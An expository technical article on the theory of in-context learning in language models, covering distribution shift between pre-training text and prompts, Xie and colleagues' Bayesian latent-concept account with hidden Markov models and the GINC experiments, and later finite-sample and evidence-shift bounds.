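# Prompting as a shift from the pre-training distribution to a prompt distribution, and what it means for the theory of in-context learning

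## Pre-training data, prompts and the gap between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its developers first fit it to a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. After that, people mostly use the model by writing a prompt and reading the continuation. A prompt can be an instruction, or a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Large models often complete the unsolved example correctly without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning. It became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3.

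It is somewhat surprising that in-context learning works at all. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes how developers train the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, while users ask it to learn from examples in prompts that don't read like ordinary documents. Theorists treat this mismatch as a gap between two probability distributions, one for the training text and one for the prompts. The gap can do harm in two different ways, which take some notation to distinguish.

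### What next-token training aims at

The pre-training distribution, written $p$, is the probability distribution of the training data. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole document is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

So anyone who has all the next-token probabilities has the distribution over documents too, and training goes after the next-token probabilities. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give the example of the context "The food was", after which a model might put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". Suppose the text in fact continues with the token $w$, to which the model $M$ gave probability $M(w\mid s)$ in the context $s$. The penalty is $-\log M(w\mid s)$, which is zero for a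 certain and correct prediction and very large for a token that the model had all but ruled out. The log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average penalty over the training distribution:

$$L(M)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log M(w\mid s)\big].$$

Which $M$ makes this smallest? Hold one context $s$ fixed, write $-\log M$ as $-\log p+\log(p/M)$, and take the average over $w$. The loss in that context splits in two:

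$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[-\log M(w\mid s)\big]=H\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can remove it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for any two distributions $a$ and $b$ is the average extra log loss from predicting with $b$ when the data follow $a$:

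$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_y a(y)\log\frac{a(y)}{b(y)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The log loss is therefore minimised only when $M(\cdot\mid s)=p(\cdot\mid s)$ in every context $s$ that has positive probability under $p$. The probability of an output of several tokens is a product of next-token probabilities, so the ideal result of pre-training is the conditional $p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})$, the distribution of what would have come next if the prompt had appeared in the training text.

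### What a prompt changes

Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the function from contexts to next-token probabilities does not change either. By the chain rule, a context $s$ followed by an output $y$ has probability $p(s)\,p(y\mid s)$ in pre-training text. When a user writes the context and the model $M$ writes the output, the pair has probability $p_{\text{prompt}}(s)\,M(y\mid s)$, where $p_{\text{prompt}}$ is the prompt distribution, from which the user's prompts are drawn. If the model fits its training data perfectly, $M(y\mid s)$ equals $p(y\mid s)$, and the two products differ only in the distribution of contexts.

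*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives the standard example. Suppose the training text contains many short biographies, which typically give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A user who wants nationalities writes "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

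This example involves several distributions. The marginal distribution of names is how often each name appears in the biographies, whatever follows it, and nationalities also have a marginal distribution. The conditional distribution of nationality given name is what the biographies imply about a person's nationality once the name is known. The prompt distribution is the process that generates the user's lists; in Xie and colleagues' set-up, it draws the examples independently and joins them with a delimiter such as a line break. The evaluation distribution, written $P$, covers the names on which the user judges the model and the answers the user counts as correct. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, would also include the answer format and the scoring rule.

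The list is very improbable under $p$, even though each line is ordinary text. In a biography, "German" is followed by words like "physicist" and almost never by "Mahatma Gandhi". *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the low probability to two transitions, from label to delimiter and from delimiter to the next input. The probability of the prompt is a product, so if each of these transitions had probability one in a million, ten of them would multiply the list's probability by $10^{-60}$.

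### Kinds of shift

Prompts can differ from pre-training data in several ways. The first two kinds of shift in the table are classical in statistics, and the table uses Zhao's definitions of them. The other two are specific to prompts made of examples, and their definitions come from *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023).

| Shift | What differs | What stays fixed | With names and nationalities |
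|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The label, given the input | The biographies are mostly of scientists, and the user asks about footballers |
| Label shift | How common each label is | The inputs, given the label | The biographies are mostly of Americans, and the user's test has equal numbers from every country |
| Task shift | The rules linking inputs to labels in prompts, against those in pre-training | Possibly the inputs | The user wants a person's last citizenship, which makes Einstein American and Curie French |
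| Query shift | The final input, against the inputs in the prompt's own examples | The rule | The list is all physicists, and the last name is a footballer's |

Label shift can change the best answer. Suppose a surname is four times as common among Czechs as among Americans, and the corpus has ten American biographies for every Czech one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios, so under $p$ the odds that the bearer is American are 10 to 4. In a test with as many Czechs as Americans, the correct odds are 1 to 4, so the best answer changes from American to Czech.

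Task shift is close to what Zhao calls concept shift, a change in the rule that maps inputs to labels. Much of the theory has assumed that it doesn't occur. According to *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), existing analyses often draw the pre-training tasks and the prompted task from the same distribution, so the prompted task is new to the model but not a new kind of task.

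Covariate shift has a second meaning, in which the input is the whole prompt. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) uses the term when the distribution of prompts changes but the distribution of the answer, given the entire prompt, does not. The paper studies linear regression, with prompts that list numerical inputs and their labels. Training on mostly positive inputs and testing on negative ones is a covariate shift in this sense, but training on exact labels and testing on noisy ones is not. The noise changes the best prediction from ordinary least squares, which treats the labels as exact, to ridge regression, which relies on them somewhat less. In the biography example, the counterpart would be a user whose list contains mistakes when the training text had none. The exact $p$ would then give too much weight to the list.

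How much a shift hurts depends on the model too. Zhang and colleagues analysed a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) cut down to one layer with a simplified, linear form of attention, trained on regression prompts. For long prompts, its prediction on a query $x$ is roughly

$$x^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs seen in training. The matrix $\Lambda^{-1}$ sits in the weights, and only the bracket comes from the prompt. If the labels follow a linear rule $y_i=w^\top x_i$ and the prompt's inputs have covariance $\Lambda$, the bracket is about $\Lambda w$, the two matrices cancel, and the answer is $x^\top w$ as it should be. This holds for any $w$ and for very general choices of query, so the model tolerates task shift and query shift. But make the inputs in the prompt's examples three times as large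 and the bracket becomes $9\Lambda w$, which makes the prediction nine times too big. Zhang and colleagues found larger, nonlinear transformers more robust to such changes, so the factor of nine belongs to the toy model. It does show concretely how a frozen function carries its training distribution along with it.

### Two ways of being wrong

Averaging the KL term over contexts gives the model's excess loss in training, the amount by which it falls short of the ideal. Suppose the user's closing queries, written $x$, come from the evaluation distribution. Then the corresponding quantity in use sits next to it:

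$$\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid s)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_s p_{\text{prompt}}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Prompting changes the distribution over contexts from $p$ to $p_{\text{prompt}}$. It also changes the target, from the continuation found in training text to the answer that the user counts as correct.

The change of weights can make approximation error, the difference between $M$ and $p$, matter more. No real model reaches the minimiser, and *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits the shortfall into a part due to imperfect optimisation and a part that even the best model of the given class would have. The effect on prompts depends on which contexts the shortfall falls on. If the total excess loss is $\varepsilon$, a single context $s$ can have a KL divergence as large as $\varepsilon/p(s)$.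 For a context that makes up a millionth of the training distribution, that is a million times $\varepsilon$. A low training loss therefore doesn't rule out very poor predictions on the unusual contexts that prompts consist of.

It is hard to check whether models do worse on rare sentences, because nobody knows the true distribution $p$ of English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used an artificial language instead. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so that every sentence had a known probability. They then trained fresh models on a million sentences sampled from it and scored 500,000 new ones. The fresh models gave the new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worst for the rarest. Some of the missing probability had gone to ill-formed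 sentences. On the training sentences, one of the models recovered the true probabilities almost perfectly after about five passes through the data, for rare and common sentences alike, so the failure was in generalising to new text. More training data reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. These models were small by today's standards, and the sizes of the errors probably don't carry over, but the direction of the effect is what one would expect from the weighting in the log loss.

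In the extreme case, a context has zero probability under $p$, which is a stronger condition than never having occurred. LeBrun and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a pond in a Montreal park filled to the brim with Diet Coke, which has presumably never appeared in any sample of English but is still far more probable than word salad. Where $p(s)$ is zero, $p(\cdot\mid s)$ is undefined and the log loss does not constrain the model's predictions. Zhao gives a short proof that training data alone cannot determine the right answer there. Two labelling rules can agree wherever the training distribution has any probability and give opposite labels on a region outside it. They generate identical training data, so any learner returns the same predictor for both, and on that region the predictor must be wrong about at least one of them. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that a model's behaviour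 outside the support then depends on its architecture and the details of training. In their regression experiments, transformers degraded more gracefully than a simpler network when the inputs moved a moderate distance from the training range, but both failed when the inputs moved further.

The other problem is target mismatch, which a better fit does not fix. Even the exact $p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})$ may not give the answer the user wants. In the Czech surname example, a perfect model of the biographies would predict "American", which is the worse guess on the user's test. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss. Language models commonly lean strongly towards "heads". If written text does too, a perfect model of text will reproduce the lean, but a user who wants the probability for an actual toss needs one half. The paper distinguishes three tasks that can require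 different probabilities over the same words: matching the text, giving the correct response and estimating the probability of an event. An exact $p$ also doesn't determine which output to produce. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) assumes next-token probabilities that converge to the true ones and finds that the right decoding rule, the rule for turning probabilities into text, still depends on the user's goal.

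It can be hard to tell from accuracy alone which problem caused a model's errors. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that accuracy varies with the probability of the answer even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. For example, models reversed a list of words more accurately when the reversed list was a likely sequence. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same sensitivity in o1, an early OpenAI model trained for reasoning, on reversal, simple ciphers and two other tasks. The models may have fitted $p$ badly on text as strange as a cipher. But a model that fitted $p$ exactly could also favour the likelier word order, if people sometimes make mistakes when they write out reversals.

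Theory can at least keep the terms apart. Xie and colleagues do it by assumption, taking the model to fit $p$ exactly so that only the second problem remains. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, carry both. For prompts with $N$ examples and an instruction that pre-training had paired with the intended task $t^*$, they show that when the examples distinguish $t^*$ from every other task and $N$ is large enough,

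$$\big|M(y\mid\text{prompt})-p(y\mid x,t^*)\big|\le\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M,$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive constants. The first term is the remaining doubt about the task, which more examples drive down exponentially. The second is the approximation error, and adding examples gives no assurance of reducing it.

Bounds of this sort need a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and KL divergence is only one choice. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

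$$\mathrm{TV}(a,b)=\tfrac12\sum_y|a(y)-b(y)|.$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative error of $b$, and so grows very large when $a$ puts real weight on something that $b$ treats as nearly impossible:

$$\chi^2(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_y\frac{(a(y)-b(y))^2}{b(y)}.$$

For a fair coin $a$ and a model $b$ that gives heads a probability of 0.7, the KL divergence is about 0.09, the total variation 0.2 and the chi-squared divergence about 0.19.

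Theorists have two main accounts of what a pre-trained model does with a prompt. In the Bayesian account, the prompt reveals a hidden concept behind the text. In the conditional-mean account, which also covers models trained on images and captions, the model returns an average under the pre-training distribution. Evidence can test these accounts on four questions: which tasks a prompt can get a model to perform, how the error depends on the size of the mismatch between the pre-training and prompt distributions, whether trained models follow Bayes' rule, and whether a user without the pre-training data can reduce the bias this mismatch causes.

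## The Bayesian view: a prompt reveals a hidden concept

Most documents stay on one subject. Someone who has read half of a biography can guess what sort of sentence comes next, and a model that predicts tokens well must likewise infer a document's subject from the text so far. The Bayesian account holds that this ability is enough for in-context learning, because the examples in a prompt share a task and the model can infer that task by the same computation.

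Xie and colleagues call this common factor a latent concept. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab post, the concept "news topics" covers the vocabulary of news stories, the way journalists write them and the relation between a story and its topic. On this view, the prompt helps the model locate a task that pre-training already covered, rather than teaching it a new one. The network can do this without storing a list of concepts and multiplying probabilities. Zhao describes the process as "amortized" inference. Pre-training uses a lot of compute to fit, once, a function whose outputs approximate what Bayes' rule would give under $p$, and the model then applies that function to each prompt.

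The Bayesian view explains why examples can help a model even when their labels are random. Min and colleagues, whose experiments the blog post reports, gave 12 models prompts with randomly labeled examples. Across 26 datasets, accuracy fell only slightly and stayed well above the accuracy without examples. A standard learning algorithm would learn nothing from random labels. But if the prompt only has to identify a task, the inputs, the set of possible labels and the format are all evidence, and random labels remove only part of that evidence. Accuracy dropped by up to 16 percentage points when they took the inputs from an unrelated news corpus or used random English words as labels.

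### Documents and prompts as hidden Markov chains

To prove anything, Xie and colleagues needed a simple pre-training distribution, and they chose a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates text from a chain of states that the reader doesn't see. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each state emits a token. In biographies the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The concept, written $\theta$, fixes the transition probabilities, so one concept might usually move from a name to a nationality and another from a name to a phone number. Every document has a single concept, which comes from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and stays the same throughout:

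$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T)=\int p(o_1,\dots,o_T\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Prompts are generated differently. The user has one concept in mind, the prompt concept $\theta^*$, and writes $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, where the last token is the label. The first hidden state of each example is drawn from the user's own starting distribution, and the later states follow the pre-training transitions under $\theta^*$. The user puts a delimiter after each example and ends the prompt with an unlabeled query $x$.

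Within an example, the transitions are those $p$ would produce under $\theta^*$. The unnatural transitions occur between examples, where the user stops after exactly $k$ tokens and starts a new one. They make the prompt improbable even under the right concept, and even if the user's starting states match the ones $p$ favours after a delimiter.

### From the prompt to a prediction

Suppose that the model fits $p$ exactly, and write $S_n$ for the $n$ examples with their delimiters. The model's prediction is then the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all the concepts:

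$$p(y\mid S_n,x)=\int p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid S_n,x)\,d\theta.$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(\theta\mid S_n,x)$ is proportional to $p(S_n,x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. Dividing every weight by $p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, leaves the proportions as they were, so

$$p(y\mid S_n,x)\;\propto\;\int p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\;e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\;p(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

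The quantity $r_n(\theta)$ is the average advantage per example, on a log scale, that $\theta$ has over the right concept in accounting for the prompt. For $\theta^*$ itself it is zero, so the exponential factor stays at 1 however long the prompt becomes. If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative number for every other concept, the other factors shrink to nothing and only $\theta^*$ is left in the average. (This step takes $\theta^*$ to have a positive prior probability, as it would in a finite list of concepts.)

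The prompt affects the inference only through the ratios of its probabilities under different concepts. The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is rare, but its probability cancels if it is equally rare under every concept, so even a very improbable list can be good evidence about its task. The formatting does harm only when it is more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one.

Suppose there are two concepts, biographies (the right one) and directories, and the prior odds of biographies to directories are 1 to 99. Each example in the prompt, such as "Albert Einstein was German", is three times as probable in a biography as in a directory. The break and the jump to a new name are twice as probable in a directory, where such jumps are common. Each example with its formatting therefore multiplies the odds by 3/2, or 1.5. The odds are about 0.87 to 1 after 11 examples and 1.31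 to 1 after 12. Without the effect of the breaks and jumps, five examples would have been enough to favor biographies. But if the jumps are four times as probable in a directory, each example multiplies the odds by 0.75, so a longer prompt makes biographies less probable.

| Examples in the prompt | Formatting costs nothing | Formatting divides the odds by 2 | Formatting divides the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
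| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 57% | 0.03% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.003% |

The table gives the posterior probability of the right concept. In the notation above, $r_n$ for the directory concept tends to $-\log 1.5\approx-0.41$ when formatting lowers the probability by a factor of 2, and to $+\log(4/3)\approx+0.29$ when it lowers it by a factor of 4.

### The distinguishability condition

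In a hidden Markov model the examples are not independent under $p$, because the state behind one delimiter carries some information into the next line. Xie and colleagues get round this by bounding how much that state can matter. They arrive at

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta)\;<\;-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)+\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average KL divergence from the prompt distribution's prediction of an example's $j$-th token to the prediction under $\theta$. The sum is the signal in one example, and it plays the part of the factor of 3. It includes the tokens of the input as well as the label. The other two terms are the most that the mismatch can cost:

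$$\epsilon_{\text{start}}=\log\frac{1}{c_5},\qquad \epsilon_{\text{delim}}=2\log\frac{c_2}{c_1}+\log\frac{c_4}{c_3}.$$

The constant $c_5$ is the smallest probability that any hidden state has of opening a document under $\theta^*$. The chance of moving to a delimiter state is at least $c_1$ under $\theta^*$ and at most $c_2$ under any other concept, and the chance of a document opening with one lies between $c_3$ and $c_4$. Xie and colleagues call $\theta^*$ distinguishable if, for every other concept $\theta$,

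$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Their Theorem 1 covers the case in which this holds. As the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt distribution, and its error rate becomes as low as that of any predictor. The theorem requires the prompt concept to be one of the concepts in the pre-training mixture. Even when the model puts all its probability on $\theta^*$, it still has to infer which hidden state the query began in, and it does so as though the text had continued from a delimiter. The theorem therefore also requires the user's distribution over starting states to be close to the one $p$ implies, within a quarter of the gap in probability between the best answer and the runner-up. The best answer then remains the most probable, though the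 model's probabilities may still be wrong. Because the theorem takes the correct answers from the prompt distribution, it doesn't cover a user whose examples misrepresent the task.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it comes from an upper bound on $r_n$, and the true value can be negative when the bound isn't. In the odds example, if we knew only that formatting divides the odds by at most 4, we couldn't guarantee that the correct concept would become the more likely one. But if the true factor were 2, it would still do so at the twelfth example. The bound can be very conservative. A chain with 100 hidden states must have some state whose opening probability is at most 1/100, so $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ alone is at least $\log 100\approx4.6$. To meet the condition, a typical example would then have to be more than 100 times as probable under the prompt distribution as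 under any rival concept, even before accounting for delimiters.

Some concepts may be too similar to $\theta^*$ to satisfy the condition. Their total divergence from $\theta^*$ over an example is at most $\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$, which doesn't grow with the example length $k$. When examples are long, the average divergence per token is therefore small, and confusing such a concept with $\theta^*$ has little effect on the prediction of a typical token. The effect on the label can be larger, however, because the divergence may be concentrated there. For example, two concepts could assign the same probabilities to names and differ only in whether a nationality or an occupation follows, and longer inputs would not help distinguish them.

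Xie and colleagues exclude this case in two different ways. Their Theorem 2 assumes that predictions vary smoothly with $\theta$, so that the label can't be vastly more sensitive to the concept than the other tokens are. Theorem 3 instead gives the query a random length between 2 and $k$, which spreads the test over all the positions after the first. Either way the excess error, in the limit of many examples, is at most

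$$g^{-1}\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}}{k-1}\right)\right),\qquad g(\delta)=\tfrac12\big[(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)+(1+\delta)\log(1+\delta)\big],$$

with the worst of the confusable concepts setting the numerator and, in Theorem 2, an extra factor for uneven sensitivity. The function $g$ converts a KL divergence into an error rate. Xie and colleagues treat its inverse as roughly linear and describe the excess error as falling roughly as $O(1/k)$. That is right for the divergence inside the brackets. But $g(\delta)$ is close to $\delta^2/2$ when $\delta$ is small, so for long examples the guaranteed error rate falls more like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Cutting the term in brackets from 0.1 to 0.025, which takes examples about four times as long, lowers the bound on the error from 0.44 to 0.22.

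### The GINC experiment

The theorems describe an exact $p$, which a trained network only approximates. To test whether the predictions hold for trained networks, Xie and colleagues built an artificial language called GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset). Each hidden state pairs an entity (analogous to "Einstein") with a property (analogous to "nationality"), and a fixed 10-by-10 table gives the token for each pair. Entities change slowly, with at least a 0.9 chance of staying the same from one token to the next. The concept is the transition matrix for properties.

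The training data had five such concepts and 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens. The experimenters used it to train GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They tested each model on prompts with 0 to 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. They counted the most probable token under the prompt concept as the right answer, so a perfect predictor would score 100%.

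Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. A four-layer transformer didn't learn from prompts at all after training on a single concept, where it had no need to infer which concept a prompt came from. It also failed after training on random data that contained every possible transition between tokens, which is evidence that variety in the data is not enough. And it failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training mixture. Large models may differ from this small one. According to the Stanford post, GPT-3 performed almost perfectly on an invented task that mapped sports to animals, and vegetables to sports. A possible explanation, also from the post, is that a concept may combine several hidden variables, such as syntax and semantics, and that a model can infer combinations that were absent from its training data.

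Some of the results go beyond the theory. The following scores are for a 50-word vocabulary and prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Accuracy on prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 |
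| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 |

The 12- and 16-layer transformers have the same loss but different accuracy, so Xie and colleagues suggest that size may help in-context learning beyond its effect on loss. But the two accuracy intervals overlap, and with a 150-word vocabulary the order reverses (98.4 against 98.1). The LSTM is better evidence that loss alone doesn't determine accuracy, because it fits the documents slightly worse than the larger transformers but does far better on prompts.

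Rearranging the examples in a four-example prompt also changed the four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order would not affect exact Bayesian inference if the examples were independent, but under GINC's own $p$ they are not. Entities tend to persist across a delimiter, so the query is likely to concern the same entity as the last example. Some of the order effect could come from $p$ itself and some from the transformer's poor fit to it, and scores from a trained model alone aren't enough to separate the two.

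Because of this persistence, the GINC prompts, which pick a new entity at random for each example, probably violate the theorem's assumption about starting states. In-context learning still worked, which further suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. In another version of the data, with more predictable transitions and 12 concepts, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered as the prompt grew. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar list format lowers accuracy at first, until there are enough examples to make up for it.

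They also ran one check on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. Five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy on short passages and five short ones gave 69.8%, although the short ones resembled the test more closely. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, while ten different ones gave 71.4%. The differences are small, and the one between repeated and new examples doesn't quite fit the hidden Markov account, in which a repeated example would count almost as much as a new one.

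Other researchers have since used GINC as a testbed. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, rebuilt it and added a version that generates new transition matrices for each document instead of choosing from five. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) used it to test a different theory. Whether models trained on real text behave in a Bayesian way is a separate question, but two papers report predictions close to the Bayesian optimum on sequences from hidden Markov models: *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026).

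### Finite prompts and imperfect models

Theorem 1 needs infinitely many examples and a model that fits $p$ perfectly. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) drops both requirements, along with the restriction to hidden Markov models. Its pre-training distribution can be any mixture of tasks in which each task has at least some minimum prior probability. It uses "probably approximately correct" learning, which concerns the number of examples needed to bring the error within a chosen tolerance of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples.

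Two constants describe how unnatural a prompt can be. Given the task, the text before and after a line break must be nearly independent, so that treating them as independent misstates their joint probability by a factor between $a$ and $1/a$. And every token must have a probability of at least $b$ in every context. If the user's examples are long and numerous enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

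$$\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}<\exp\!\Big[-\frac n2\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\theta^*\|\theta)-8\log\frac1{ab}\Big)\Big],\qquad n>\frac{16\,k^2\log(1/\delta)\,\log^2(1/b)}{\mathrm{KL}(\theta^*\|\theta)^2}.$$

This has the same structure as the odds example, with a signal from each example, a penalty for formatting, and exponential decay if the signal is larger than the penalty. (The main theorem as printed omits the 8, but its proof relies on this inequality.) The penalty also covers wrong labels. The result still holds if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, as long as the tasks differ enough in other respects, which fits the experiments of Min and colleagues. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

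The number of examples needed is finite but not small. Since no token has a probability below $b$, a single token can change the odds between two tasks by a factor of at most $1/b$, so the divergence for a whole example is at most $k\log(1/b)$. This can exceed the penalty only if the example has more than eight tokens, which probably rules out a line like "Marie Curie was Polish". Even if every example reaches the maximum divergence, the second inequality requires $n>16\log(1/\delta)$, or 48 examples for 95% confidence, whereas users often get good results from a handful. The theorem is valuable for its exponential rate, but its constants are far too pessimistic to guide practice.

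The allowance for imperfect training is also limited. Wies and colleagues assume that the model's error is below a small bound in every context, but training doesn't ensure this for contexts that are rare under $p$.

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023; a different group from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) derived the error from training instead of assuming a bound on it. They begin with a perfect model and note that the posterior predictive integral is Bayesian model averaging, a known statistical procedure. This holds for any architecture, which helps explain why LSTMs managed GINC as well as transformers did. They also show that a modified form of attention computes the average exactly in a linear model with Gaussian noise. Under further conditions, the output of ordinary attention becomes proportional to this average as the prompt grows without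 limit.

To measure performance they add up the log loss over the successive answers $r_1,\dots,r_t$ in a prompt. Suppose that the concepts differ only in how they answer queries and not in which queries they make likely. The joint probability that a perfect model gives to the answers is then an average over concepts, and an average of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(r_i\mid\text{prompt}_{i-1})\;\ge\;p(\theta^*)\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(r_i\mid\text{prompt}_{i-1},\theta^*).$$

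Here $\text{prompt}_{i-1}$ is everything before the $i$-th answer. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the model's average loss is at most $\log(1/p(\theta^*))/t$ higher than that of a predictor given $\theta^*$ from the start. If the right concept has a prior probability of 1%, as in the odds example, the excess is at most 0.38 per answer after 12 examples and 0.1 after 46.

The bound needs no distinguishability condition, partly because the model can predict well without determining which of two similar concepts is correct. The set-up is also easier, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues leave out delimiters and pre-train on sequences of examples, so the prompt's format adds no error. The bound is of little use if no concept in the prior fits the task, and that case needs separate bounds.

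For an imperfect model, they add a second term, proportional to $\kappa$ times the pre-training error, which shrinks with more text and a deeper network. The factor $\kappa$ limits how much more probable any prompt can be among users than in the training data, $p_{\text{prompt}}(s)\le\kappa\,p(s)$. It can be modest for prompts that resemble the training sequences, but for a list with ten one-in-a-million transitions it could approach $10^{60}$, and the bound would be too loose to be useful. The theory therefore handles imperfect training well only where prompts look much like training data, but the puzzle for Xie and colleagues was that prompts don't look like that data.

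### When the text inside the examples shifts as well

Xie et al. and Wies et al. allow unusual transitions between examples but assume that the text within each example follows $p$, given the concept. Users, however, abbreviate and write in styles that the training text may lack. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai et al., 2026) extends the Bayesian analysis to such prompts.

They start from the ambiguity of a prompt, $A(x)$, defined as one minus the posterior probability of its most probable task. "Albert Einstein was" is ambiguous, since "German", "a physicist" and "wise" could all follow. Without examples, the error is at most the pre-training error plus $A(x)$. With $n$ examples that all point to the same task as the query, the second term becomes, up to a small addition for imperfect separation between the examples,

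$$\big(e^{2T\phi}\,c\,\varepsilon\big)^{n}A(x).$$

The exponential accounts for the effect of text before a delimiter on the text after it. $T$ is the maximum document length, and $\phi$ is the largest such effect on a token's log-probability. The constant $c$ is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of two tasks, and $\varepsilon$ is small when each example is unambiguous by itself. The error bound shrinks exponentially with more examples if the product in brackets is below 1, and grows with each example if the product is above 1. Jiao and colleagues connect the second case to examples failing to help, although a growing upper bound doesn't prove that accuracy falls.

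The condition is again stronger than Bayes' rule requires, because each example has to outweigh the prior and identify the task on its own. In the odds example, a single line raises the odds of the right concept from 1:99 to at most 3:99, so directories are still the more probable concept. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though the accumulated evidence eventually identifies the right concept.

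Jiao and colleagues introduce the shift in wording in their analysis of chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples write out intermediate steps of reasoning. They call it evidence shift. For every task and every preceding text, the distribution of the next token in prompts may differ from the one in pre-training by up to $\eta$ in total variation. A second quantity, $\Delta$, measures how far the prior over sequences of tasks differs between prompts and pre-training, because a worked solution may combine steps that never occurred together in the training text. With both kinds of shift, the error bound contains the term

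$$3nR\,(\eta+\Delta),$$

where $R$ is one over the probability of the prompt, taken under $p$ or under the prompt distribution, whichever makes it larger.

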